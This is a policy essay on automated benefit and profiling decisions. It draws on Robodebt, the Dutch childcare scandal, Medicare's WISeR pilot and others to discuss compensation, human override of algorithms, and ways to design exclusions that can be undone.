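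It seems right not to demand six-figure sums from families who had relied on an official decision, since doing so would look much like the original scandal. But nobody knows how many awards depended on letters that the authority had in fact sent. About 34,000 parents were recognised as having faced official bias in at least one year, and someone would have to go through their files by hand to count the cases that involved letters. Individual assessment did not guarantee accuracy, because the caseworkers had to rely on the records of the institution that had caused the harm.

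### Robodebt

Australia's government had better records of what it had taken. Between 2016 and 2019 it used its Robodebt scheme to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Entitlement depended on fortnightly earnings, but the tax office supplied annual figures. The computer divided each person's annual figure by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then spends the other half on benefits with no earnings. The computer spreads her yearly income of A$26,000 evenly, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and calculates that she owes money for the 13 fortnights in which she truthfully reported no income. Averaging works for people with steady earnings, but people who move in and out of work are more likely to need benefits. Correcting the record would not help her, because the yearly total is accurate and the mistake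 is using it to work out what she earned each fortnight.

After a court ruled the scheme unlawful, the Australian government agreed to refund more than A$720 million and drop a further A$400 million in demands, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. It did not ask people to prove what they had earned years earlier, because debts based on averaged income gave it no legal right to the money. It announced the refunds in May 2020 and made most of them within about a year. Some of the people who got refunds had probably been overpaid benefits.

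The refunds did not compensate anyone for the distress or for the time they went without the money, but a class action did a little. In June 2021 the judge in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021) approved a settlement of A$112 million, or about A$280 each for 400,000 people before legal costs. The government paid the money as interest (Human Rights Law Centre, *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*). It also promised not to pursue the invalid debts and accepted court declarations that it had not validly made some of its decisions, which undid those decisions from the start.

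A public inquiry then found new evidence about what ministers and officials had known. It also linked the scheme to at least three suicides. The claimants' lawyers appealed against the 2021 settlement and alleged misfeasance in public office, which involves knowingly misusing a public power or being recklessly indifferent to whether its use is lawful. The government agreed to pay another A$475 million, or up to A$548.5 million including legal and administrative costs. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court set aside the old settlement and approved the new one (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*).

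The claimants' law firm expected to start paying people before the end of 2026, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. The government is changing the law so that the compensation does not reduce anyone's benefits. This is sensible, because compensation that counted as income could cause a new exclusion from benefits.

TRT World puts the total cost at A$2.4 billion. That figure seems to include debts that people never paid, since the refunds and the two settlements come to only about A$1.4 billion.

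### Individual assessment and blanket repayment

The Australian refunds were much faster than the Dutch reviews, but Australia was only returning sums already in its accounts, while the Netherlands was also trying to find out who had suffered an injustice and what had happened to them since. Australia's compensation for the wider harm also took until 2026. People had to register by 6 March 2026 or lose the right to claim, as the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned.

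Whether to check each claim depends partly on cost. Suppose a government pays P to each victim, a share q of applicants are victims, and a review costs R. Paying everyone costs P per applicant, while reviewing everyone and paying only the victims costs R + qP. Reviews therefore save money only if R is less than (1 − q)P. With the Dutch recognition rate of 63% and the minimum payment of €30,000, a review would have to cost less than about €11,000. This assumes that reviews make no mistakes and that the same people apply either way, but a promise of €30,000 without questions would attract more applicants. Even with reviews, Dutch applications rose from about 31,000 in April 2021 to almost 70,000, though publicity could also explain some of the increase.

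Australia avoided this problem because the agency could work from its own list of averaged debts, so nobody had to apply for a refund. Blanket repayment works best when an institution knows whom it harmed and how much it took. Ines's city would know both if it found that one faulty payroll file had caused its computer to stop a hundred allowances.

Fairness is harder to judge. Australia's refunds varied with what each person had paid, so they required no proof and still matched one part of the loss. The flat Dutch payment of €30,000 may be far more than a parent lost over a small demand that the authority soon withdrew, and far too little for one who lost her house. The Dutch routes for claiming further damage are meant to limit this mismatch. If a parent repaid less than €2,000 a year over one or two years, her later troubles are not automatically attributed to the demand, according to the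 Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). An exception applies if she was living at or below the subsistence level, because a small debt can do a lot of damage to someone with no savings.

Individual assessment can respond to such differences, but it favours people who can keep papers, find a lawyer and tell their story well. It also makes victims ask the state to believe them again. The two cases suggest using blanket repayment to correct the wrongful decision and individual assessment to address its consequences. A government can immediately return all the money it took without legal authority, then spend its caseworkers' time on people who lost more than money. The Dutch operation did the full review first, and parents could claim for a lost home only after completing it.

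### Whether compensation is all that anyone can owe

A sceptic could say that restoration is a mistaken idea, because nobody can change the past and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. On this view, Marek and Lidia cannot get last year back, so the agency should pay them a fair sum and stop talking about restoring anything.

This is right about much of what follows from an exclusion. The Dutch government itself accepts that for some parents and children no sum can fully make up for what happened. But they can ask for more than money. An agency can also correct a record, cancel a decision from the start and explain what it did, often cheaply and however long ago it made the mistake. Fikre wanted the government to acknowledge that it had wronged him and to be prevented from doing so again, which a cheque would not have achieved. The Chorzów judges required Poland to undo the consequences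 "as far as possible" and to pay for what could not be undone.

If compensation were always enough, an agency could exclude eligible people whenever it was willing to compensate them. Marek could receive a fair sum every year and never get the benefit on time.

The sceptic's stronger objection is to overly ambitious redress. A government that promises to put everyone exactly where they would have been has to work out how thousands of lives would have gone, and people wait while it does so. The Dutch government extended and improved its schemes for further damage several times to help parents as much as possible. Some parents then put off claiming because they expected a better scheme. In March 2026 the government told parliament that it would make no more changes.

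## When a human can override the system

The Dutch and Australian governments would have spent far less if they had stopped their wrongful demands before sending them. Laws on automated decisions mostly try to prevent such mistakes by having a person check the computer's output. This helps only if the person can reject the output and is good at judging when to do so.

### What a reviewer needs

A human override is a person's power to set aside the system's output in a particular case. An official who reviews the flag on Ines's housing allowance has this power only if she has the authority to release the money. Needing her supervisor's agreement weakens that authority but doesn't remove it.

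She also needs information that the system lacked. If she sees only the payroll file and cannot ring the old laundry, she can only repeat the system's reasoning. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) quotes a related warning from a 2020 Dutch judgment that people who use a self-learning system do not understand why it has found a link, and that an authority relying on it therefore cannot properly justify its decisions.

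An official who must deal with 40 flags in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has about 11 minutes to check each one, which may not be enough to reach an employer.

Finally, she must not suffer for overriding the computer. If she has to write a page to justify each override but can confirm a flag with one click, she has a reason to confirm. The risks to her are also uneven, because an auditor may trace a payment to a fraudster back to her, while a claimant she wrongly excludes may never complain.

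### Before the decision, afterwards, by exception or for everyone

An agency can have someone review every flag before acting on it, as DWP does with requests for advances. This protects people who would never have complained, but staff must also spend time on the flags that are correct.

Review on request is cheaper because staff look only at disputed cases. But it usually comes after the exclusion, and many people lack the means or knowledge to ask for it (Green, 2022, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*).

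An official with discretion may also make an exception for an unusual case, such as that of Ines, who missed a deadline while she was in hospital.

Someone can also suspend the whole system. This is the best remedy when the rule itself is wrong, as it was in Robodebt. Officials reviewing one debt at a time would have had to notice the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times.

### What a careful reviewer achieves

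Suppose a system flags 1,000 people, 600 of them wrongly. A careful reviewer clears half of the wrong flags (300) and mistakenly clears a tenth of the valid ones (40). A reviewer who usually defers to the computer clears only a tenth of the wrong flags (60). The table assumes that he also clears a tenth of the valid ones.

| | Wrong flags cleared | Valid flags released | People still wrongly excluded |
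|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Deferential reviewer | 60 | 40 | 540 |
| Careful reviewer | 300 | 40 | 300 |
| Suspending the system | 600 | 400 | 0 |

The deferential reviewer does no better than choosing flags to clear at random, since 60% of the flags he clears are wrong, the same share as in the whole pile. The careful reviewer does much better, but 300 of the 660 flags she upholds (45%) are still wrong. She clears 300 wrong flags and 40 valid ones, so, leaving aside her salary, her review is worthwhile unless releasing a valid flag is more than 7.5 times as bad as wrongly excluding someone.

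Counting overrides does not show how good a reviewer is. The careful reviewer clears 340 flags, but someone who cleared 340 at random would free only 204 wrongly flagged people and would also clear 136 valid flags. To tell the two apart, the agency has to recheck samples of the flags each reviewer cleared and upheld.

The timing of the review matters as much as the reviewer's skill. Suppose the careful reviewer sees only the cases of people who ask for a review, and a fifth of the 600 wrongly flagged people ask. She reviews 120 wrong flags and clears 60, no more than the deferential reviewer who sees every flag.

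### Mistaken scores at a child-welfare hotline

Reviewers' success rates are hard to measure, because researchers seldom know which outputs were wrong. A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave them an unusual opportunity to measure them. In August 2016 the county began showing staff on its child-welfare hotline a risk score from 1 to 20 for each reported family. The staff decided which families to investigate. If the model predicted a particularly high risk that the authorities would remove a child from home, the system labelled the investigation mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

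The fault fed some incorrect data into the model, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the staff did. Their data covered 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017.

The staff took the tool seriously but did not always follow it. After they began using it, they investigated 71% of the families whose correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, up from 58% of comparable families before. But they investigated only 66% of the families that the system labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it wrongly labelled mandatory.

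Staff were best at noticing when a score was too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the rest. Scores that were too high made no such clear difference to how often staff investigated, except in the highest band. This is less encouraging for people facing exclusion, because a wrongful flag resembles a score that is too high.

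The figures for mandatory labels give a rough idea of what such staff might achieve with the 1,000 flags. Staff in that study skipped 43% of the mistaken investigations, which would correspond to freeing 258 of the 600 wrongly flagged people. They must also have skipped somewhat under 34% of the correctly labelled ones, which would correspond to dismissing up to 136 of the 400 valid flags. The comparison is loose, since an investigation is not a refusal, and staff could have good reasons not to investigate a family with a correct high score, such as a recent visit. De-Arteaga and colleagues also judged the labels against the model's own corrected scores, which could be wrong about a child.

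The hotline met most of the conditions for an override. Staff heard the call and could open the county's records, which showed the correct data even when the model had used incorrect data. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers did not know whether people hired later would do as well.

### Why people often override badly

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on how governments should use algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by computer, 14 stressed officials' discretion and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. All of them relied on people to notice and correct a computer's mistakes, but Green concluded from the research then available that people could not do this reliably.

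One reason people may not override a system is automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's output even when available information shows it is wrong. People may fail to act because the computer raised no alarm, or may act on a false alarm. For example, London police who used live facial recognition believed its matches were correct about three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

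People also reject good advice, like the drivers in Moor's example who make safe cars dangerous. Green cites evidence that American judges often kept defendants in jail before trial when an algorithm recommended releasing them. Judges were also often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining the algorithm's output did not reliably help, and in some studies it made people trust incorrect advice more.

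Most of this research is at least five years old, and much of it concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Someone who overrides a prediction is usually guessing too, but many flags in benefits systems concern a fact an official can check. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that research on automation bias has mostly looked at tasks with a knowable answer, while research on people's distrust of algorithms has mostly looked at predictions. If this difference reflects how people behave, benefits officials are more likely to accept a wrong flag than to reject a right one, and the agency should make sure they check the disputed fact.

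Green also doubts that review on request leads to better decisions. But a reviewer who hears from the claimant, as HMRC's staff eventually did, has information that the people in most of these experiments lacked.

Green also objects that human oversight protects the agency. Blaming the person who signed the decision lets managers keep a bad system. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the software blamed its users. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the detectives had not chosen to buy it.

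In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Showing judges a score is only useful if it can change a sentence, and in that case a bad score can still lead to a bad sentence despite the judge's involvement.

### Making agencies justify the system first

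Green would require an agency to justify a system before using it for important decisions. The agency would first ask whether the use is unacceptable no matter how accurate the system becomes, as he believes police use of facial recognition is. If it isn't, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

When the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, it can make most decisions, and too much human involvement may make them worse. When the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, people should decide alone. In other cases people should also decide alone unless tests show that the algorithm helps them. Ines's flag would fall into this last group, because deciding whether she has two jobs takes little discretion, but the payroll match is unreliable.

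An agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together would have to test the combination. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then testing the officials who would do the work. The agency would publish the results, and an elected body or the public would have to approve the system before anyone used it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. After approval, the agency would keep tracking overrides.

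Green's proposal moves the burden of proof from claimants, who can't run experiments, to the agency, which can. It would take time and money, and officials may be more careful when they know researchers are watching them. Approval can also become outdated, as HMRC's pilot results did when it dropped the payroll check, so the proposal would work only if an agency had to seek approval again after a change like that.

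Green does not propose removing people from these decisions, and even a well-justified system would leave them some mistakes to correct.

### What European and British law require

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation relying on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

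Organisations may be tempted to add an official who approves everything, so that their decisions are not "solely" automated. The *SCHUFA* ruling made this harder, because a credit score that largely determines a refusal now counts as an automated decision even if a bank employee signs the letter. Earlier in 2023, as Biber reports, an Amsterdam appeals court had found automated decisions at the taxi platforms Uber and Ola, which calculated drivers' "fraud probability scores" and deactivated accounts on suspicion of fraud. These rulings identify decisions that need safeguards, but they do not ensure that the person who intervenes is good at finding mistakes.

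In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The new wording would list the conditions under which organisations may automate decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to automated decisions. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. Lenders could therefore justify automatic refusals more easily, though applicants could still ask for human intervention.

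Britain has loosened its rules more. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, and since February 2026 organisations have generally been free to automate significant decisions. They must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules apply to sensitive information, such as health data. These requirements do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. More people now depend on asking for a review, which will help few of them if few ask.

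Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals more directly with the reviewer's abilities. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations using these systems must give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The two articles cover much of what a reviewer needs, but neither addresses how she or her employer is paid, or requires the organisation to measure how many mistakes she catches.

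The Commission has proposed postponing Article 14, along with other rules for high-risk systems, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest for benefits and credit.

### Medicare's reviewers and their employers' income

A Medicare trial in the United States shows how payment can work against an override. Medicare, the public health insurance for Americans who are 65 or older or have disabilities, had rarely required approval before treatment. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, announced a six-year trial of such approval in *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025). The trial, known as WISeR, began in six states in January 2026.

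Medicare's review program covers 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. The worry is reasonable, as CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes had risen nearly 700% in two years. A doctor can request approval in advance, or treat the patient and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. Six technology companies carry out the reviews, using AI to help.

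On paper, the reviewers have most of what they need. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says CMS wants as many automatic approvals as possible, but a qualified clinician must review every refusal. A human therefore checks the decisions where a mistake would deny a patient treatment. The clinician sees the medical documents and normally has to decide within three days. After a refusal, the patient's doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a specialist.

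The incentives are less sensible. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives the formula for what a company earns when it refuses a request in advance and the refusal stands:

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is what Medicare typically spends on the treatment in that area. The discount is the share of claims for it that Medicare's contractors were already refusing in 2025 as medically unnecessary. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on measures such as accuracy and speed.

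Suppose the benchmark is $1,000 and the discount is 10%. A company with the best quality score earns $225 for the refusal, and one with the worst score earns $202.50. Neither earns anything for an approval. The multiplier applies to all of a company's refusals, but it can never take away more than a tenth of the total. If wrongful refusals bring in more than a tenth of a company's payments, it earns more by making them and accepting the worst score than by making only correct refusals.

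CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that other safeguards discourage wrongful refusals. A company pays to handle resubmissions and is paid only once per patient for a given service, however often it refuses. It loses that payment if the doctor resubmits successfully or wins an appeal. CMS also audits decisions and can remove a company from the programme.

These safeguards work best when doctors persist. Suppose handling a resubmission costs the company $50, and every doctor who resubmits after a wrongful refusal succeeds. If a share q of doctors resubmit, the company gains on average from wrongful refusals when 225(1 − q) > 50q, which holds until about 82% of doctors resubmit. CMS's audits might still catch these refusals, and most clinicians presumably want to decide correctly. The formula determines the company's income, not the clinician's pay. But a clinician who approves a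 request that the software would have refused costs her employer money, so she may be under pressure to refuse it.

The appeal process also favours the company. A doctor can formally appeal against a refusal only after she has provided the treatment and submitted the claim, and Medicare has denied it, so someone must first risk having to pay the bill. If the patient goes without the injection, there is no claim to appeal, and the company keeps its payment.

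CMS's own actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, a newsletter article that opposes the programme. The digital rights group EFF sued for CMS's records and found that two companies had refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more requests than it approved. This does not prove that its refusals were wrong, since CMS chose these services because it suspected that doctors were overusing them. But CMS required Virtix to submit a plan for correcting its performance. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that within three months CMS had sent at least four of the six companies requests for such plans or for information.

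Two health researchers, Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, compared the six states with the rest of the country. In the first half of 2026, WISeR was associated with a 15.0% fall in visits for steroid injections in the spine and a 19.5% fall for the other services, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The figures also do not measure how often clinicians overrode the software. To find that out, CMS would need to count the requests that clinicians approved against the software's recommendation, and have independent doctors recheck a sample of the refusals.

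CMS started the programme without the kind of approval that Green recommends. It introduced WISeR through a notice. A later legal decision, reproduced in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), concluded that the notice was a rule that CMS had to submit to Congress, because it substantially affected the rights of patients and doctors. Submission would have given Congress a chance to object, but it would not have required CMS to prove that clinicians could catch the software's mistakes.

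One company proposed a temporary override of the entire system. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, which handles requests in Ohio, warned CMS that its software was unfinished and not fully tested. CMS would not delay the start, so Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Doctors in Ohio were still complaining of long waits in March. One said he or she had waited more than six weeks for the tracking number that Medicare assigns to each request, and had cancelled patients' operations in the meantime.

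## Designing profiling systems whose exclusions can be undone

Even careful reviewers miss some wrongful exclusions. An agency that expects this can design its system to find these mistakes quickly and limit the damage they do before someone reverses them.

### The record, the legal effect and the consequences

A decision's reversibility is how fully and how quickly people can undo it. It can differ a great deal between the decision's record, its legal effect and its consequences.

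Suppose Ines's city stops her housing allowance in April and discovers its mistake in June. A clerk can delete the second wage from her record in a minute. To reverse the legal effect, an official has to cancel the suspension from its start date and pay the missing months. This may take a week or two, but then the city owes her nothing. Whether the consequences can be undone depends on what Ines did in the meantime. If her sister lent her the rent, she can use the back payment to repay the loan. If she missed the rent and the landlord let the flat to someone else, a payment from the city won't get it back.

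The consequences of an incorrect record can become serious on the day the rent is due, even though the record itself is as easy to correct after a year as after a day. In 2026 New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (MSD) wrongly suspended thousands of payments because of a backlog of paperwork. MSD lifted some of the suspensions before the next payment was due, so those people lost nothing. *When the Welfare System Gets It Wrong, an Apology Is Not Enough* (Hickey, 2026) lists possible results for others, such as an empty fridge, unpaid rent and missed medication.

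Wrongful approvals can be hard to undo too. A fault in Immigration New Zealand's new computer system let through 32 visitor visas without the required human assessment. The agency traced them and reopened six, but visitors had already travelled on 20 of the 32, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Rogue immigration system approved visas*. Those trips did no known harm, but an agency may never recover a payment to a fraudster. It therefore has to weigh the irreversible losses from wrongful approvals against those from wrongful exclusions.

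### Before the payments stop

An agency can first check a flag against a second source before it contacts anyone, so that an error in one file does not reach the claimant. The second source must be independent of the first. Rechecking the payroll file in Ines's city would show the same two wages, but a call to her old employer would settle the matter. When the DWP reviewed claimants' immigration status in 2023, it searched its own and the Home Office's data for any other valid status, further application or pending appeal, and contacted only those whose entitlement it still could not establish (DWP, 2023).

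Such checks take staff time and clear some ineligible people, such as an emigrant who is still on a British payroll. Good data sources can also be hard to find. HMRC has tested or is considering border-entry records, tax returns and credit reference data, but the National Audit Office reports that HMRC has not yet found another source that reliably improves its judgement of who lives in Britain.

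The agency can also give notice before a decision takes effect, so that the claimant can point out a mistake while she still has the money. DWP allowed 14 days in its 2023 review, and HMRC now allows a month. New Zealand's yearly reviews allow at least 20 working days, according to MSD's *Appendix 1*. The main cost is the money paid to ineligible people in the meantime.

A notice works only if it arrives and staff process the reply. In New Zealand, an IT update disrupted the emails that told people a letter was waiting in their online account. Other people replied in time but lost their payments anyway, because the review date passed before staff had processed their replies. The ministry could have prevented these losses by pausing the deadline when a person replied. DWP's new automated reviews of Universal Credit send the first notice by text, email and online account, with reminders from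 day 8, according to Homeless Link's *Universal Credit Automated Claimant Reviews*. This should help people who would otherwise miss a letter, but not those whose replies staff haven't read.

An agency that feels it cannot wait can take a partial or temporary measure, such as withholding a quarter of the payment or suspending it for two weeks. A suspicion then affects the claimant less than a finding would. The agency loses some money to ineligible people and has to manage a more complicated payment.

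Temporary measures also tend to last. Stevens mentions an MP who had heard from 29 constituents about suspended Universal Credit payments. Claimants may have fewer rights during a suspension than after a refusal. According to a February 2011 passage in DWP's *Suspension and termination guide*, they could not appeal against a suspension, but they could ask DWP to change it at any time or seek judicial review. A suspension should therefore have an end date, when payments restart unless an official has decided the case.

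The agency can also cap the number of new cases it opens each week at the number its staff can review. Without a cap, the queue keeps growing and wrongly excluded people wait longer. HMRC opened about 2,000 child benefit enquiries in the first seven weeks of its 2025 rollout and more than 21,000 in the next six. It opened 9,839 of them in the two weeks from 13 October, around the time it realised something was wrong.

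A cap on enquiries lets some ineligible claims run longer. HMRC had planned to find about 75,000 incorrect claims in five years. After restarting the scheme, it raised its cap from 50 to 100 enquiries a week. If half of those enquiries found an ineligible claimant, reaching 75,000 would take almost 29 years. A low cap therefore makes sense while an agency is learning whether its system works, and HMRC planned to raise the cap further if monitoring went well.

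New Zealand's experience shows why the cap should depend on actual workloads. MSD is checking about 330,000 people a year. If they all replied, staff would have 110,000 changes to process at the one-third rate MSD expected, but 264,000 at the 80% rate it actually saw.

### When to stop a payment before hearing the claimant

Giving notice costs money if the claimant is ineligible, and stopping her payments at once does harm if she is eligible. Let p be the chance that she is ineligible. Let L be the money the agency would lose for good by paying an ineligible claimant during the notice period, and H the harm that a wrongful stop would do even if the agency later paid the arrears. On average, giving notice costs pL and acting at once costs (1 − p)H. Acting at once is therefore better only if

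pL > (1 − p)H, which means H < pL / (1 − p)

HMRC found the claimant ineligible in 39% of the cases it has decided in its first rollout. Four weeks of child benefit for one child is £108.20 at the 2026–27 rate. On these figures, stopping the money at once is better only if a wrongful stop does less than about £69 of harm on average.

| Chance that the claimant is ineligible | Stopping at once is better if the harm is below |
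|---|---|
| 10% | £12 |
| 39% (HMRC's first rollout) | £69 |
| 50% | £108 |
| 61% (HMRC's pilot) | £169 |
| 90% | £974 |

It is hard to know whether the average harm was below £69. HMRC's average compensation payment was £63, but too few families received one for that figure to be a good guide to the harm the rest suffered. A few bad cases can also raise the average a lot. If one family in ten suffers £1,000 of harm and the others £10 each, the average is £109. In that case HMRC should have given notice, even though it would have made little difference to nine families in ten.

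The £69 limit depends on several assumptions. The calculation treats a pound of harm to a family as no worse than a pound lost by the state, and many people would give the family's pound more weight. It assumes that HMRC never recovers what it pays to ineligible people. If it recovered half, the limit would fall to about £35. It also assumes that everyone HMRC classed as ineligible really was, although some had only failed to reply. On the other hand, it assumes that notice protects every eligible person. If only four in five replied in time, notice would prevent fewer wrongful stops, and the limit would rise to about £86. The calculation leaves out staff costs and the possibility that stopping the money prompts people to reply.

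Harm also differs from person to person, and an agency can often find out who is most at risk. Social Security Scotland's *Reviewing a decision to suspend payments* (2017) requires staff to consider a claimant's finances before suspending a payment and again if she asks for a review, even if she has not mentioned hardship. If staff reviewing the decision know little about her finances, they should talk to her.

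Withholding part of a payment can be worthwhile when stopping it completely isn't, because losing a whole payment usually does more than five times as much harm as losing a fifth of it. Suppose that stopping the £108.20 completely would do £200 of harm, and that harm rises with the square of the share withheld. With p at 39%, stopping the payment saves £42 and does £122 of harm on average. Withholding a fifth saves £8.44 and does £4.88 of harm on average.

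The calculation treats p as known, but an agency may later discover that its estimate was wrong. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a similar problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They asked whether to develop a natural area now when later information might show that it was worth preserving.

Suppose a dam would be worth €10 million, and the valley it floods will prove to be worth either nothing or €18 million, with equal chances. The valley is worth €9 million on average, so building today looks better than never building. But suppose the government can find out what the valley is worth by waiting a year, which would reduce the dam's value by €1 million. It then gets €9 million from the dam if the valley is worthless and €18 million from the valley if it isn't, or €13.5 million on average. The extra value of being able to decide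 later is called option value.

HMRC faced this kind of uncertainty when it moved from the pilot to the rollout. If it had believed that a wrongful stop did £100 of harm, the pilot's 61% would have justified stopping payments at once, but the rollout's 39% would not. HMRC could have given notice first and switched to immediate stops once it had reliable figures. Because it started with immediate stops, thousands of families had already gone without the money by the time it had those figures.

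Option value is a reason to start cautiously, but it doesn't justify waiting indefinitely. Money paid to ineligible people during the notice period may also be unrecoverable. Waiting is useful only if the agency uses the time to find out whether its flags are right.

### Flags that expire and logs that last

A flag should expire after a fixed period, say six months, unless an official renews it on fresh evidence. This stops an old suspicion from counting against someone for years, as the entries about Rahinah Ibrahim did. Renewing flags takes work, and some ineligible people will escape because nobody reviews their case before the flag expires. When staff clear a claimant, the agency should note why, or the same faulty record may trigger another flag the next month.

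An agency should keep its log of exclusions for longer than it keeps the flags themselves. For each exclusion, the log should record the data the system used, their source and date, the version of the rule it applied, and when the payment stopped and restarted. If the agency later finds a mistake in a file or a rule, it can search the log for everyone affected.

New Zealand had no such log for its 2026 suspensions, so an official had to open a person's file to tell whether the backlog had stopped their payments. The ministry could soon count the pensioners and veterans who lost their winter heating payments through a gap in the law, because they had several recorded facts in common. Its first count was 14,862, which it later raised.

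The Otago Daily Times reported at the time that when journalists asked about the backlog in August, the ministry could not say how many people had lost payments or for how long, because the information was in individual files. The ministry did say that it had restarted and backdated all the payments, according to the newspaper's *People missed out on benefit payments after second MSD error*. Willow-Jean Prime, an opposition MP, objected that if the ministry had repaid everyone, it must know how many people there were.

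Staff working through the backlog might have restarted each payment without recording that the suspension had been wrong. But without a list of the people affected, nobody could check that the ministry had reached them all.

MSD went through 51,000 files one by one to get a figure for its September review. At ten minutes a file, that would have taken 8,500 hours. If MSD had logged when each reply arrived and each payment stopped, one search could have produced the count. The review still did not settle the matter. The Otago Daily Times reported in *More beneficiaries may have had payments wrongly suspended* that the ministry would not say how many others there might be.

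Logs can require expensive changes to old software, and they create another sensitive file that the agency has to protect and eventually delete. But an agency without them may have to build something similar later. DWP built a special tool to record its progress through a large review of disability benefit cases, according to its *PIP administrative exercise for MM completion report at 17 November 2025* (2025).

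### Reaching everyone the mistake affected

After an agency corrects a record, other organisations may still hold the old version. Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation that corrects or erases personal data to tell every recipient it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person the data is about asks, the organisation must also tell her who the recipients are.

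A duty to notify recipients of corrections prevents a corrected mistake from surviving in copies, but the organisation has to keep a list of everyone it has sent data to. The duty covers only the data and does not oblige recipients to reconsider decisions they have already made. An agency could go further by asking recipients which decisions relied on the false entry. It could also stop sending copies and have other bodies consult the original record each time, so that a correction takes effect everywhere at once, although a new mistake would spread just as fast.

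If a rule turns out to be faulty, the agency can reverse every exclusion that depended on it, without waiting for people to complain. New Zealand did this with its heating payments. Work and Income told people in its *Winter Energy Payment update* that they did not need to do anything. The responsible minister said those affected had their money within 48 hours, according to the Otago Daily Times' *'I accept responsibility'*. Bulk reversal helps people who would never have appealed, though it may also restore payments to some who were ineligible for another reason.

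The 48 hours leave out most of the delay. A member of staff first raised the problem on 30 April, but senior managers did not hear of it until 13 August, 105 days later. The complaints had looked like individual concerns. An agency could notice such a pattern sooner if it recorded which rule each complaint was about. It could also suspend a rule automatically once staff had overturned a certain share of its exclusions.

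Complaints reveal only the mistakes that people contest, so the agency should also check a random sample of excluded people. HMRC could check 300 of the 9,010 claimants whom the National Audit Office counted as ineligible. If 30 of them turned out to be eligible, HMRC could estimate that about 10% of the whole group were, with a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, or between about 600 and 1,200 families. The checks would take time, and people who really had emigrated might be hard to reach.

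Finally, the agency can publish how long it takes to reinstate people it wrongly excluded, so that managers and the public can see when corrections are slow. HMRC could say that it had completed 76% of its enquiries into eligible claimants by mid-November 2025 and 93% by the end of December, but not how long people had waited for their money.

The published waiting time should run from the day the payment stopped to the day the money arrived, and include people who are still waiting. Suppose an agency restores 80 people's payments after ten days each, while another 20 people are still waiting after 100 days. The average for completed cases is ten days, but the average for all 100 people is 28 days so far. Publishing the figure may also put pressure on staff to shorten the wait by approving claims without checking them or refusing them to close the case. Random checks would help expose both.

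### Cost, fraud and carelessness

Ten safeguards would be excessive for a refused store card, but where people stand to lose the money they live on, an agency may be able to afford more safeguards than it thinks. HMRC estimated from its pilot that the travel-data scheme and some smaller checks would save £389 million over five years and cost £28 million. That is about £14 saved for every £1 spent, and the government usually expects at least £3. HMRC could therefore have spent another £100 million on safeguards and still met that standard. The estimate may prove too high, and giving notice would itself reduce the savings, but even with half the savings, HMRC would have had about £37 million for safeguards.

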